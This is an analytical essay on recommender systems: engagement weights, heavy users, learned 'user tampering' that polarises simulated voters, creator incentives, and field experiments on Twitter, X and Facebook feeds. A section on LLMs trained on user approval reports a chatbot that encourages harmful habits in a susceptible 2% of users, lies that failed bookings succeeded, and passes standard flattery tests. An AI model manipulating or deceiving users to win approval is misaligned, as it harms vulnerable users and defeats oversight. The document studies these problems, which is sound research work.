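An engineer might object that this reads too much into individual weights. Nobody at X has to believe that copying a link is 40 times as good as a like, because the company keeps whichever set of weights does best in A/B tests. On this view, the weights should be judged together by their results. Platforms do change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes, and Facebook eventually chose a better weight for the angry reaction by looking at outcomes.

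This is a good defence of not knowing what a weight means, but a weaker defence of the feed, because it depends on which outcomes the company looks at and how it trades one against another. When one of Kuaishou's tests raised time in the app but lowered comments, somebody had to decide whether that was an improvement. This is the question about P and Q on a larger scale. The Facebook case also took about three years, and the company was running tests the whole time.

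A platform could test its weights against a closer measure of what users want, such as survey answers about whether a post was worth their time. That would answer much of the objection, but the platform would still have to decide how much each user's answers should count.

### Whose responses count

Most metrics are totals, and people respond at very different rates. Suppose 90 of an app's 100 users respond to one post a day and the other 10 respond to 20 posts each. Those 10 supply 200 of the 290 daily responses, or 69%.

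If a new set of weights gets 10% more responses from the ten heavy users and 20% fewer from everyone else, the total rises from 290 to 292. That looks like a small success, although nine in ten users are responding less. Averaging each user's percentage change instead gives a fall of 17%.

Response weights can widen the gap. If the ninety only like posts, while half of the ten heavy users' responses are comments worth eight likes each, the ninety contribute 90 points a day and the ten contribute 900, so a tenth of the users supply 91% of the total the company is trying to increase.

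Heavy users influence other people's feeds indirectly. The formula for each person's feed uses that person's own predicted responses, but heavy users supply most of the records the model learns from and most of the total the company uses to compare one set of weights with another. If the company derives the weights from correlations across pooled responses, heavy users shape the weights too.

Adding up responses across users has some merit, because it weights people roughly by how much of the feed they see, and someone who spends three hours a day in an app has more at stake in how it works than someone who opens it once a week. But how much people use the feed depends partly on how well it suits them. Someone who opens the app for five minutes, finds nothing but arguments and closes it adds almost nothing to the total, so a change to the weights that would have suited her has to succeed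 in testing on other people's responses. Metrics that count each person once give her the same weight as everyone else, but one such metric, the share of users who return the next day, measures only whether she comes back.

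## When changing the user earns more reward

A metric that counts each person once still measures only what users do, not how they came to want to do it, and the recommender may have influenced that. Researchers use the term "preference shift" for a change in what a user likes or believes that is caused by the items a recommender shows. Such a shift can increase the reward.

In an invented example, an app can either show a user what she already likes, which earns 0.5 clicks at every step, or spend one step on items that shift her tastes towards something easier to supply. That step earns only 0.2 clicks, but each later step earns 0.9.

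| What counts | Keep her tastes | Shift her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One step | **0.5** | 0.2 |
| Two steps | 1.0 | **1.1** |
| Ten steps | 5.0 | **8.3** |
| All future steps, γ = 0.4 | **0.83** | 0.80 |
| All future steps, γ = 0.5 | 1.00 | **1.10** |

With an endless horizon, the two policies tie when

$$\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma} = 0.2 + \frac{0.9\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which gives γ = 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that, shifting her tastes earns more. The news recommender DRN used a discount factor of 0.4 and Taobao's system for new products used 0.5, so a threshold like this one falls within the range that designers use.

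The reward is one point per click in both columns, with no term for persuasion. The numbers also don't show what kind of shift this is. She might have learned to love jazz, or become so angry about politics that she opens every story about it.

### Shifts that a system causes in its own users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early general account of the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It can make users easier to predict by driving away the unpredictable ones or by changing the interests of those who stay.

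Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would raise a system's score, and hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour. Short-sighted training usually hides the incentive to change users, because the benefit arrives after the system has stopped counting. They tested how reliable this is with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

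| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating loses a learner half a point now and adds a full point to the next step, so it is an investment, like the 0.2-click step in the app. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should never cooperate, and simple learners didn't. But when an outer procedure trained many learners side by side and kept replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the learners often cooperated, although each one's discount factor was still 0.

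Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, failed in three of five runs even without an outer procedure, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last move, so it was in effect comparing the reward for cooperating after cooperating (0) with the reward for defecting after defecting (−1/2). Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore does not guarantee a short-sighted system.

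The A/B testing that Gilbert and colleagues call human-driven RL resembles the outer procedure. In the app example, a two-step test would keep the version that shifts the user's tastes, even if the ranker only predicts the next click. Krueger and colleagues studied automated procedures, not product teams, but the selection works similarly.

They also built a toy news recommender, in which a user's interest in a topic rises whenever the top article is about it. Adding the outer procedure made the predictions more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers stress that some shift was bound to happen because they wrote it into the environment's rules. To remove the incentive, they proposed rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the game but not in the news recommender.

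### How user tampering works

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied user tampering in recommenders that plan ahead. User tampering is a learned policy of changing users' opinions because changed users yield more reward. They explain where it comes from with the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to open an article about federal politics.

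Something that the recommender does not observe therefore affects what happens next. Kasirzadeh and Evans add it to a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how a system's decisions lead to its reward. What a user reads can change her opinions, so one chain of arrows runs through them:

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{user's opinions} \to \text{later response} \to \text{reward}$$

A system that maximises total reward has an incentive to change the user's opinions if it can and if doing so raises later rewards. The reward function doesn't need a separate term for persuasion, because the extra clicks already count towards the total. The system also doesn't need an explicit model of opinions, as long as it can learn that some sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks.

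They call tampering learnable when both conditions hold. A policy exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect preferences. This test is broad enough to include a music service that plays a little jazz now because the listener will grow to like it.

In user tampering, the system changes the user, while the rule that scores the system still counts each click correctly. Most published remedies for reward tampering, in which the system alters that rule, therefore don't carry over. One that might is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences, instead of her actual clicks. But if she then became interested in politics on her own, she would keep getting recommendations based on her old interests.

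### The simulated voters

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on five simulated users, each of whom receives 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A click earns 1 and anything else 0, with a discount factor of 0.999. The users start with these chances of clicking on a post from each source:

| User | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
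| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 0.75. The same rule applies to right-wing users who see left-wing posts, raising their chance of clicking on right-wing posts. The rule simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

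The researchers trained a recommender by Q-learning, then ran it 10,000 times on each user. It showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the run, which let it identify them. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it mainly showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom the recommender had no means of changing, mostly got what she already liked. The same phases appeared with four users who were not included in training.

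Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.2, an invented figure. Showing her four right-wing posts gets 0.4 clicks in total and raises that chance from 0.40 to the ceiling of 0.75. The 26 left-wing posts that follow get 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9. Showing her only left-wing posts would get 12.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude one that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever has done best. The crude policy earned similar reward, which they take as a sign that safe policies can do nearly as well. That is doubtful, because about three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side and polarise the user. The crude policy isn't designed to polarise anyone, but it still collects some of the extra clicks that result, so the comparison doesn't show what a policy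 would earn without changing users.

For a quarter of the session, the recommender tampers with people by showing them content from the other political side. This is the opposite of a filter bubble, in which people see only what they agree with. With these particular users, a rule requiring political balance in everyone's feed would cause some of the same polarisation.

### Predicting shifts and penalising them

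In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that before deploying a new policy, companies estimate how it would change their users. They train a network to estimate a user's preferences at the next step from the service's existing records, which show the lists of items each user saw and what she chose. Preferences don't appear in the records, so the researchers have to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and they judge the network by how well it predicts those choices.

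To try out a new policy, Carroll and colleagues let it pick a list, simulate the user's choice, add both to her history and repeat. Many such runs give a range of possible future preferences. They then compare these with "safe shifts", changes that the designers are willing to trust. They use two safe shifts. One is no change from the user's original preferences. The other, which they call a natural preference shift, is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random.

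The penalised version of the reward at each step is

$$\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

All three terms score the item the user chose. The first scores it by her present tastes, the second by her original tastes and the third by the tastes she would have had under random recommendations. The weights ν set how much the last two count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. Tastes and items are directions on a circle, so a score runs from 1 for a perfect match, through 0 for indifference, to −1 for the opposite of what she likes.

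The table gives the average totals for simulated users. The short-sighted policies have a discount factor of 0 and the long-horizon ones 0.99. (The published sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.)

| Policy | By present tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
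| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon policy got the most engagement, but from users who were now choosing things they would originally have been indifferent to. The short-sighted policy also changed users, though less. A short horizon therefore reduces the incentive to shift users but doesn't prevent all shifting. Gilbert and colleagues said much the same of bandits.

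The penalty cut the long-horizon policy's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Few companies would call that drop slight, as Carroll and colleagues do, because companies treat a 1% gain as a success. The penalised policy's high sum is also unsurprising, because the policy was trained on the same three terms that make up the sum.

Designers can never see real people's true preferences, so a more useful test is to train policies without them. The researchers trained two more long-horizon policies entirely on users simulated by the learned model, then scored them using the true preferences of the original simulated users. The penalised policy scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model's estimates ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised policy at 7.17, more than twice its true score. A team relying on those estimates would have picked the better policy but underestimated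 how poorly the other served users.

### Who decides which shifts are safe

In this scheme, the designers choose which shifts count as safe and how much weight each gets. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their own two choices are rough. Used alone, the first would lead to a system that tries to keep people exactly as they were, which the researchers don't want. The second is a proxy for an ideal they can't measure, which is how a person's tastes would develop if she could see everything available and take it all in.

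Random recommendations are a poor substitute for that, because they reflect whatever is in the catalogue. If four fifths of the videos on a service are celebrity gossip, a drift towards gossip counts as natural. The simulated catalogue contained every type of item in equal amounts, so the problem didn't arise there.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) makes keeping the user's tastes constant the whole objective. In its model, a user's tastes move towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes, so pleasing her is almost trivial. The recommender only has to find one item she mildly likes and keep showing it. With a step size of 0.1, a user whose affinity for an item starts at 0.5 on a scale up to 1 would reach 0.83 after ten viewings and 0.97 after twenty. A recommender could score very well this way without learning anything about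 her original tastes.

One proposed alternative is to reward the recommender for how closely a user's present tastes match her original ones. If the catalogue is varied enough, the recommender can choose a mix of items whose effects on her tastes roughly cancel out. This suits someone who wants a service to leave her opinions alone, but not someone who joined a music app to broaden her taste.

Any such scheme also requires a model of how each user would change under each policy, and a company could use the same model to find the policy that changes people most. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022), explores deliberate influence of this kind, using rewards designed to make a recommender polarise or depolarise simulated users. Sparr writes that the thesis is not meant to prove that such influence is happening now,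 or even that it is possible with current methods.

### Users who were built to change

One objection to simulations like these is that the researchers programmed the users to be changeable. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users polarise because they were coded to. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users. So the experiments show that a learner can find a way to change users when there is one, but not that real people are changeable in the same way.

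The models also differ in how they assume people change. In Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, exposure to a topic always increases interest in it, while in Dean and Morgenstern's model the effect depends on whether the user liked the item. Neither model includes boredom, though Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire of very similar recommendations. The best tampering policy in one model could be useless in another.

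Whether shifting a user earns more reward also depends on the size of the effect. In the opening example, a shifted user clicks 0.9 times per step. If she clicked 0.52 times instead, shifting her would earn more reward only with a discount factor above about 0.94. The system would also have to detect a gain of 0.02 clicks per step among everything else that affects behaviour. Spotify's researchers had the same signal-to-noise problem with rewarding retention.

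People might also resist being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models users who become less likely to click whenever their opinions have moved too far from where they started. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions are both far enough from their own, they eventually stop clicking and the recommender no longer affects them directly, though it can still influence them through friends who keep clicking. A platform would lose clicks by pushing such users, so it has less incentive to try. But the model assumes that people notice their opinions drifting, and they may not if their views move only a little each week over two years.

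These points make large, deliberate-looking tampering less likely on today's services, most of which rank by short-term predictions anyway. But the incentive still exists whenever a system has some effect on users and a horizon long enough to benefit from it.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*SimUSER* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to simulate users. In one trial, a recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films, then asked them to rate 500 films chosen at random. Their ratings for those two genres rose, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and their ratings for very different genres tended to be lower. Nobody wrote a rule that exposure raises liking, but the effect is well known in psychology and presumably appears in the language models' training data, so they may simply be reproducing it. The paper calls for validation on other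 data.

The closest evidence from real people is a large randomised field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). A platform ran a temporary content-moderation campaign meant to do social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from it, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender and not just to persuasion or novelty, partly because the recommender had changed the mix of content categories in users' feeds.

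This is good evidence for the loop that user tampering depends on, in which behaviour changes recommendations and the new recommendations sustain the behaviour. It doesn't show a recommender shifting anyone's tastes to earn more reward. The campaign started the change, and it may have revealed interests that people already had. The paper acknowledges that possibility and suggests using such campaigns to discover users' hidden preferences.

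Better evidence will be hard to get. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback loops in recommenders, notes that experiments on live services tend to be short and constrained by platform policies, while simulations can run for any length of time but depend on their assumptions. A preference shift that takes a year would be too slow for most live experiments to capture, and a simulation could not confirm that it happens to real users. A convincing test would randomly assign users to short-horizon and long-horizon versions of a recommender, measure their tastes outside the app before and after, and check whether the long-horizon version had learned to produce any change.

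### Language models trained on approval

Language models trained on users' reactions, as Meta's chatbot was on hearts, are a useful comparison. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot to get approval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but some gave them for encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

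Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original. Average results could hide the same pattern in a recommender, since a policy that is fine for 98% of people can look fine overall.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the lying stopped, but the chatbot began talking people out of booking.

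The therapy conversations lasted one turn, so the chatbot couldn't change someone and benefit later. It found people who were already susceptible, which is different from user tampering and doesn't need a long horizon. A third setting comes closer to user tampering, because the chatbot nudged undecided users into risky choices and those who then had a good experience gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic, and they tested none of this on real users. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so long-horizon manipulation remains as unproven for chatbots as it is for recommenders.

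### Influence that isn't manipulation

Content is often meant to change people. A good history documentary leaves some viewers wanting to watch more history, and teachers hope their students' tastes will change over the school year. Krueger and colleagues say that auto-induced shifts are not inherently bad, and give the example of a collision alarm, which changes the data it receives by preventing crashes. They also say that designers shouldn't want to block changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

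One way to separate manipulation from legitimate influence is to ask whether the user approves, but her answer can depend on when she is asked. After her preferences shift, she judges by her new tastes, and in Dean and Morgenstern's model she would end up delighted with whatever single item the recommender had picked. Before the shift, she may reject something she would have been grateful for, just as some people who now love opera were reluctant to go the first time.

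Another way is to look at how the influence works. An editor might show a left-wing reader right-wing articles so that she meets the best case against her views. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation also shows her right-wing posts, and her clicks could be the same in both cases. But the editor would be content if the articles convinced her, whereas the recommender's policy depends on her recoiling from the posts. If they made her more moderate and less inclined to click, training would change the policy. The editor could also tell her why he chose the articles without making them less effective. The recommender's posts would probably work less well if she were told they were chosen to make her angrier at the other side.

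A click reward does not capture these distinctions, since the recommender earns 0.9 per step from both the new jazz lover and the newly furious reader. Penalising every shift would penalise the recommender for both changes. Krueger and colleagues suggest instead removing the incentive to change people without adding an incentive to keep them the same. Arguments and good music could still change people, but the recommender would gain nothing by selecting items for that effect. However, the short-sighted policy in Carroll and colleagues' experiment was not meant to gain from changing users' tastes, and it still changed them.

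## Effects on creators and public debate

The simulations of preference shift allow users' preferences to change but keep the catalogue fixed. On a real service, the people who make the posts and videos can see which ones get an audience. If exposure depends on clicks, some creators will start making things that get more clicks.

Gilbert and colleagues call this exo-feedback, short for exogenous feedback. A deployed policy changes something outside the environment that its designers modelled, and that change alters the conditions in which the policy works. Their example is a recommender that leads YouTube creators to use outrage and conspiracy theories to grab attention. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a news recommender trained to maximise clicks. Its designers treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors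 learn to write clickbait headlines. Both examples are hypothetical, but they show how a reward function can miss the damage. The news recommender's reward function scores each response to a headline but has no term for a general decline in the quality of headlines.

Exo-feedback doesn't require reinforcement learning. A ranker that only predicts clicks can cause it, because creators respond to the exposure they get, whatever method produces it.

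Designers could include creators in the model. Gilbert and colleagues mention research that lengthens the horizon so that the recommender accounts for what keeps both creators and users on the platform. That might stop a service from showing new creators' work to too few people. But a system that can predict how creators respond to exposure also has an incentive to steer them, just as a long-horizon system has an incentive to change its users.

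### What exposure is worth to a creator

A small invented model shows how the incentive works. Two creators share 100,000 showings a day in a feed, and each earns the same amount per showing. Each can make calm videos, which 4% of viewers respond to, or angry ones, which 6% respond to. The feed gives the first creator a share of

$$s_1 = \frac{r_1^k}{r_1^k + r_2^k}$$

where *r* is a creator's response rate and *k* sets how strongly exposure follows response. With *k* = 1, an angry creator competing with a calm one gets 60,000 showings. Suppose angry videos also put off sponsors, which costs the creator as much as losing 6,000 showings a day. The table gives her daily earnings, in thousands of showings.

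| She makes | The other makes calm videos | The other makes angry videos |
|---|---|---|
| Calm videos | 50 | 40 |
| Angry videos | 54 | 44 |

Each creator earns 4 more by making angry videos, whatever the other does. Both therefore switch, and each ends up with 44 instead of 50. Meanwhile, responses on the platform rise from 4,000 to 6,000 a day, so its engagement metric improves by half.

If *k* were 0, exposure would not depend on response and neither creator would switch. With *k* = 2, a creator who switched to anger while the other stayed calm would get about 69,000 showings, so switching would be worthwhile even if its drawbacks offset as many as 19,000 of them. Feeds that put the highest-scoring items at the top probably behave more like the *k* = 2 case.

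An A/B test can miss all of this. Suppose the platform now splits showings equally and tries the new rule on a fraction *f* of them. Switching gains a creator 10,000 × *f* showings but still loses her 6,000, so it increases her total only when *f* is above 60%. In a test on 1% of users, or even half, both creators would keep making calm videos. They would switch after the full launch, when the company no longer has a comparison group. If they switched earlier, users in both groups would see the angry videos, so the comparison would still miss the change.

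The model rewards anger only because viewers respond to it. If they responded more to clear explanations, the model would push creators to explain things clearly. Rewarding return visits also creates incentives. Spotify's podcast score favours shows that listeners can come back to often, so a producer could respond by splitting one long documentary into twelve episodes.

*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a related loop between a ranking algorithm and its users' behaviour. It examines how the weight the ranking gives to popularity affects engagement, misinformation and polarisation. According to its subtitle, social media algorithms fuel misinformation and polarisation.

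On Twitter, a tweet's exposure depended heavily on the response it received. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that the algorithm cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. However, the boost for likes grew with the response rate only up to the fifth of twelve bands.

According to internal documents behind The Wall Street Journal's report on Facebook's points, one Polish political party's social media team estimated that its posts had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative after the 2018 change, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. The team decided what to post, and the incentive it described matches the one in the model, though the figure is its own estimate and a party might rather blame Facebook than itself. The marketing agency that advised its readers to write forwardable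 posts, after X published its response weights, was recommending a similar adjustment.

### Twitter's ranking and what users wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what an engagement ranking selects. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown.

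Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed together in random order. They rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also judged the author's leaning and hostility, and reported whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each political side. Finally, they said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

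The table shows the average difference in ratings between the engagement feed and the chronological feed, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average tweet in the engagement feed above about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
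| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Strength of political leaning | | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm selected political tweets that were angrier and more hostile than those the accounts people followed were posting at the time, and readers wanted the selected political tweets less. Milli and colleagues repeated the content analysis using labels from the language model GPT-4 instead of readers' judgements, and found differences in the same direction.

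The researchers expected readers to feel happier and less angry with the engagement feed, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and people should return to things that make them feel good. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, the other three emotions in the survey. This casts doubt on the idea that optimising for retention will filter out unpleasant content, although the study didn't measure whether anyone came back.

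Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed than with the chronological one, so a test judged by time spent would have favoured the engagement feed.

The researchers built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then took the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement feed, and they made readers happier.

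But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. It was calmer partly because readers no longer heard from their opponents, and their views of the two sides after reading were not significantly different from those with the engagement feed. A designer who rewards stated preferences has to decide whether less anger justifies removing opposing voices.

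The increase in exposure to the reader's own side may be avoidable. Each of about twenty tweets could receive one of only three scores, so many must have tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, the feed contained much less of that hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. The small pool of tweets may also have contributed to the original result. Twitter had selected about half of the pool for engagement, so it may have included few of the civil tweets from the other side that readers might have welcomed.

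The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas someone scrolling can skip most of them. Each person's feeds were captured at a single moment, so the results can't show whether a slightly worse opinion of the other political side lasts until the next day.

### Do feeds change political attitudes?

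Several experiments have tested whether such effects last. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Their results, published in 2023, showed that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes over periods of up to three months. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) set out to explain this puzzle in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

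Another experiment from the same election left the algorithm in place but changed what it showed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Participants saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. Their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures, including how extreme their views were and whether they believed false claims. This is good evidence that a moderate change in the mix of sources does little to the politics of long-time Facebook users within one campaign.

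Both Meta experiments changed the feeds of people who were already used to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues could also study people who switched the algorithm on, because in 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. About 76% of their participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers paid participants to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, so some switched to the algorithmic feed, some switched away from it, and the rest kept the feed they had. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

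Switching the algorithm on raised engagement and moved opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Positive views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 percentage points less common among those who switched. A combined index of the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in either direction.

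The researchers think the explanation lies in whom people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. It increased the chance of seeing a conservative post by about 20%, and of seeing a liberal one by about 3%. People who switched it on began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. In those feeds, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off keep the accounts it led them to follow, so it still partly influences what they see.

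This could explain the null result at Meta too, since years of recommendations had helped shape nearly every participant's list of friends and pages. Alternatively, people who had chosen X's chronological feed may have reacted unusually. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after they reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

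| Study | Platform and period | Change or comparison | Duration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Engagement feed against chronological feed for the same people | One survey | Angrier, more hostile political tweets; worse view of the other side just after reading |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 election | Algorithm switched off | Up to three months | No detectable effect on attitudes |
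| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | Facebook, 2020 election | A third less like-minded content | During the campaign | No detectable effect on attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | About seven weeks | Views on current events moved right when switched on; little change when switched off |

The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The X experiment found no effect on party loyalty or on affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one. The Meta experiments also found no effect on polarisation. The X experiment did change opinions about issues in the news that summer, which are probably easier to shift than loyalties formed over decades. Milli and colleagues measured readers' immediate reactions to individual tweets, which are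 more fleeting still. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether thousands of small reactions add up over several years or fade quickly.

The main finding on X rests on only about 1,200 participants, the quarter of the study who started on the chronological feed, and the shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but a year before he endorsed Trump. The effect may therefore differ on Instagram, or on X today.

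### A simulated society

No platform can test how the same country would have developed under a different reward function, so some researchers use simulations. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a small society in which people repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with their contacts. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each person either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone, and tends to copy contacts who are scoring better. A person may also try to replace a contact who defects, and the recommender then proposes someone new.

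Carvalho trained one kind of recommender, which he calls aligned, to maximise the final number of cooperators, and another to maximise engagement, measured as the number of contacts replaced. The two rewards conflict because people only want to replace contacts who defect, so a society of cooperators stops using the recommender, while one with many defectors keeps using it. Job-matching services have the same conflict between serving users well and keeping them engaged.

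The engagement maximisers usually left few people cooperating, but in a society of 30, the best of them left about half cooperating. A reward can therefore be wrong in principle and still do tolerably well in some conditions, so it is risky to judge a reward by a single good result.

Carvalho was surprised to find that a hand-written rule matching cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors produced less cooperation than recommending people at random. He suspects that segregated defectors rarely met anyone worth copying, though he didn't test this.

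He then let recommenders compete in a society of 1,000 people, who could adopt the recommender of a contact who was doing better. He couldn't train policies at that size, so he used simple rules instead. The aligned recommender proposed random cooperators, and the engagement maximiser proposed random people. The "local rule" in the table, which needs no recommender, replaces a bad contact with one of that contact's own contacts. In each case, the challenger starts with 10% of the population.

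| Recommenders present | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| Local rule only | 0% |
| Engagement only | 6% |
| Aligned only | 52% |
| Engagement challenges local rule | 0% |
| Aligned challenges local rule | 36% |
| Aligned challenges engagement | 47% |
| Several recommenders challenge local rule | 43% |

Carvalho concludes that competition generally leaves the society better off, but the table supports a narrower claim. Cooperation rose when the competitors included a recommender that proposed cooperators, while competition between the engagement recommender and the local rule did not raise it. The aligned recommender also did best when it had no rivals. Competition helped by letting a better recommender enter, which is useful only if somebody builds one and people can switch to it.

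The stand-in for the engagement maximiser is also a weak one. When the aligned recommender challenged it, the society replaced nearly six times as many contacts as the society that used the stand-in alone. So in these runs, more engagement sometimes went with more cooperation, perhaps because mixed societies took longer to settle. Carvalho suggests that a recommender trained to compete might learn to treat people well until it dominated and then exploit them. That seems plausible for services people find hard to leave, but he did not simulate it.

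Treating the share of cooperators as the social good is also a judgement. It makes sense in this game, where a pair earns the most points when both cooperate. Outside the game, cooperation can be harmful, as when companies fix prices or people organise to harass someone. The measure also leaves out what happens to a defector whom everyone drops. A different measure could rank the same recommenders differently, and the simulation can't show which measure is better.

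### Separating the reward from everything else

Engagement rankings might promote hostile posts only because people like them. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news media and members of the US Congress, in which people shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own. An algorithm with no information about politics would learn to show more posts about the opposing group. Milli and colleagues also cite studies of YouTube in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than recommendations.

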